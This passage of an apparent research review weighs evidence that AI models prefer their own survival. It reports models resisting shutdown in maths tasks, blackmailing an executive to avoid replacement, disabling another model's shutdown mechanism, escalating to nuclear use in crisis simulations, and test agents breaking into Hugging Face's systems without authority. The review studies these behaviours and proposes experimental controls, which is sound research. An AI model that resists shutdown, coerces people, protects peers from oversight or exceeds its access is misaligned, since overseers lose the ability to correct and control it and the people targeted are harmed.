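A model with a stable preference for survival should show it in other situations too. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that the poison would kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the food trials, obeyed every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually shared the last of its energy, obeyed only a third of the time, although it always obeyed when the path was safe. So a model's willingness to kill for energy did not predict whether it would save itself by disobeying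 an order.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

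All the games included nuclear threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions.

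Agents that never concede can't reach many bargains, so these results seem to support the argument for conflict. But much of the models' behaviour may come from the characters and situation Payne gave them. In the games about a rising power, for instance, the models always argued for acting before the opportunity passed. Payne counts this as support for power transition theories, but the models were told in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have made any concession look like defeat.

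The comparison between games with and without a deadline is more informative. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, and its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75 percent. Like the AI system in Saklakov's model that expects an early shutdown, a player that is about to lose anyway has little reason for restraint. But Payne didn't run any scenario both with and without a deadline, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

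Researchers could test whether the aggression comes from the models or from the role they were given by keeping the payoffs the same and having the models bargain over server time for two companies. They could also have people play the same crisis. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, so the role may not explain all of the aggression.

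### Resisting shutdown and replacement

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

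The models may have been protecting themselves or just trying to finish the maths. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out which. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look through the computer's files.

| Condition | Complied at once |
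|---|---|
| Shutdown warning during the task, with no instruction in advance | 7% |
| Instruction in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that allowing the shutdown came before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model had finished the task | 100% |

The last condition removes the conflict between the task and the shutdown. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake should still have resisted, but Gemini never did. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply without advance instructions, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle, which supports another part of the explanation.

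BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project, repeated part of the work with 100 runs of o4-mini per condition. Resistance fell from about 15 percent to zero when the instructions were clearer. Even if a model never resisted in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be about 0.3 percent, which could matter for a system that runs millions of times a day.

Thorstad argues that Schlatter's results provide little evidence about catastrophe, because nothing harmful was at stake, there was only one kind of task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. But one commenter on the DeepMind team's write-up replies that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. An explicit instruction can stop the behaviour in cases people have foreseen, but they will not foresee every case. Another participant answers that if models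 reliably obey a plain statement of priorities, the problem becomes much easier to solve. Researchers could help settle this by testing whether a general instruction to defer to people still works in tasks that last for weeks, and in situations the instruction doesn't mention.

The models' behavior in a test by Anthropic is harder to attribute to an assigned task. In the test, a model learns from fictional emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it. According to Anthropic's account, as quoted beneath the DeepMind write-up, most models resorted to blackmail even when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others did not believe the claim about the replacement. Anthropic suspected that the causes were a mix of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and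 distrust of the set-up. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* adds that explicit safety warnings did not end the blackmail.

This is better evidence of a preference for survival than the maths test, but the emails resemble a thriller plot, with a secret and a deadline. One control would be to tell the model that an ordinary accounting program, rather than the model itself, is going to be replaced. If the model blackmailed the executive just as often to save the program, the story would explain its behaviour better than a wish to survive. Another control would be to keep the threat to replace the model, but make its only way to prevent this filling in a dull form and giving up something it usually tries to get.

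Models have also protected one another. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had a good history together. One of the researchers told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing tasks. If this behaviour is robust, separate AI systems might side with one another against people, although in Rehm's fishery models usually put themselves ahead of other AI agents. Repeating the test with a helpful human colleague whose account was due for deletion would show whether models protect AI systems in particular.

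### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had no authority to do so. In August, the AI evaluation organisation METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

The break-in alone does not show why the agents did it. They may have been trying to score well on the test, like the boat-racing AI that circled endlessly for points. Such an attack can do real harm even if the agents want nothing for themselves. OpenAI could check whether the score was the motive by running a sealed copy of the test and telling the agents that a break-in could not improve their score. If they still attacked, wanting to score well would be a poor explanation.

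None of this evidence shows an agent gathering real resources for a purpose of its own. Masumori and Ikegami's simulation comes closest, because nobody gave its agents a goal. In a version with plenty of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were once they had enough energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. But the energy was simulated, and the prompt told the agents they would die without it. Automated programs that collect training data for language models have used up a real shared resource. Willis and colleagues note that these programs overloaded some small code-hosting websites and took them offline. But the programs were competing for data on behalf of the people who ran them.

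The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that agents have no such preference, because few of these experiments would have revealed one. The agents usually had a task or a story that explained what they took. A more direct test would let an agent finish its work with computing time to spare, then let it easily buy more at a small price per hour. If the agent kept buying hours it had no use for, under several differently worded prompts, that would be much stronger evidence of the preference.
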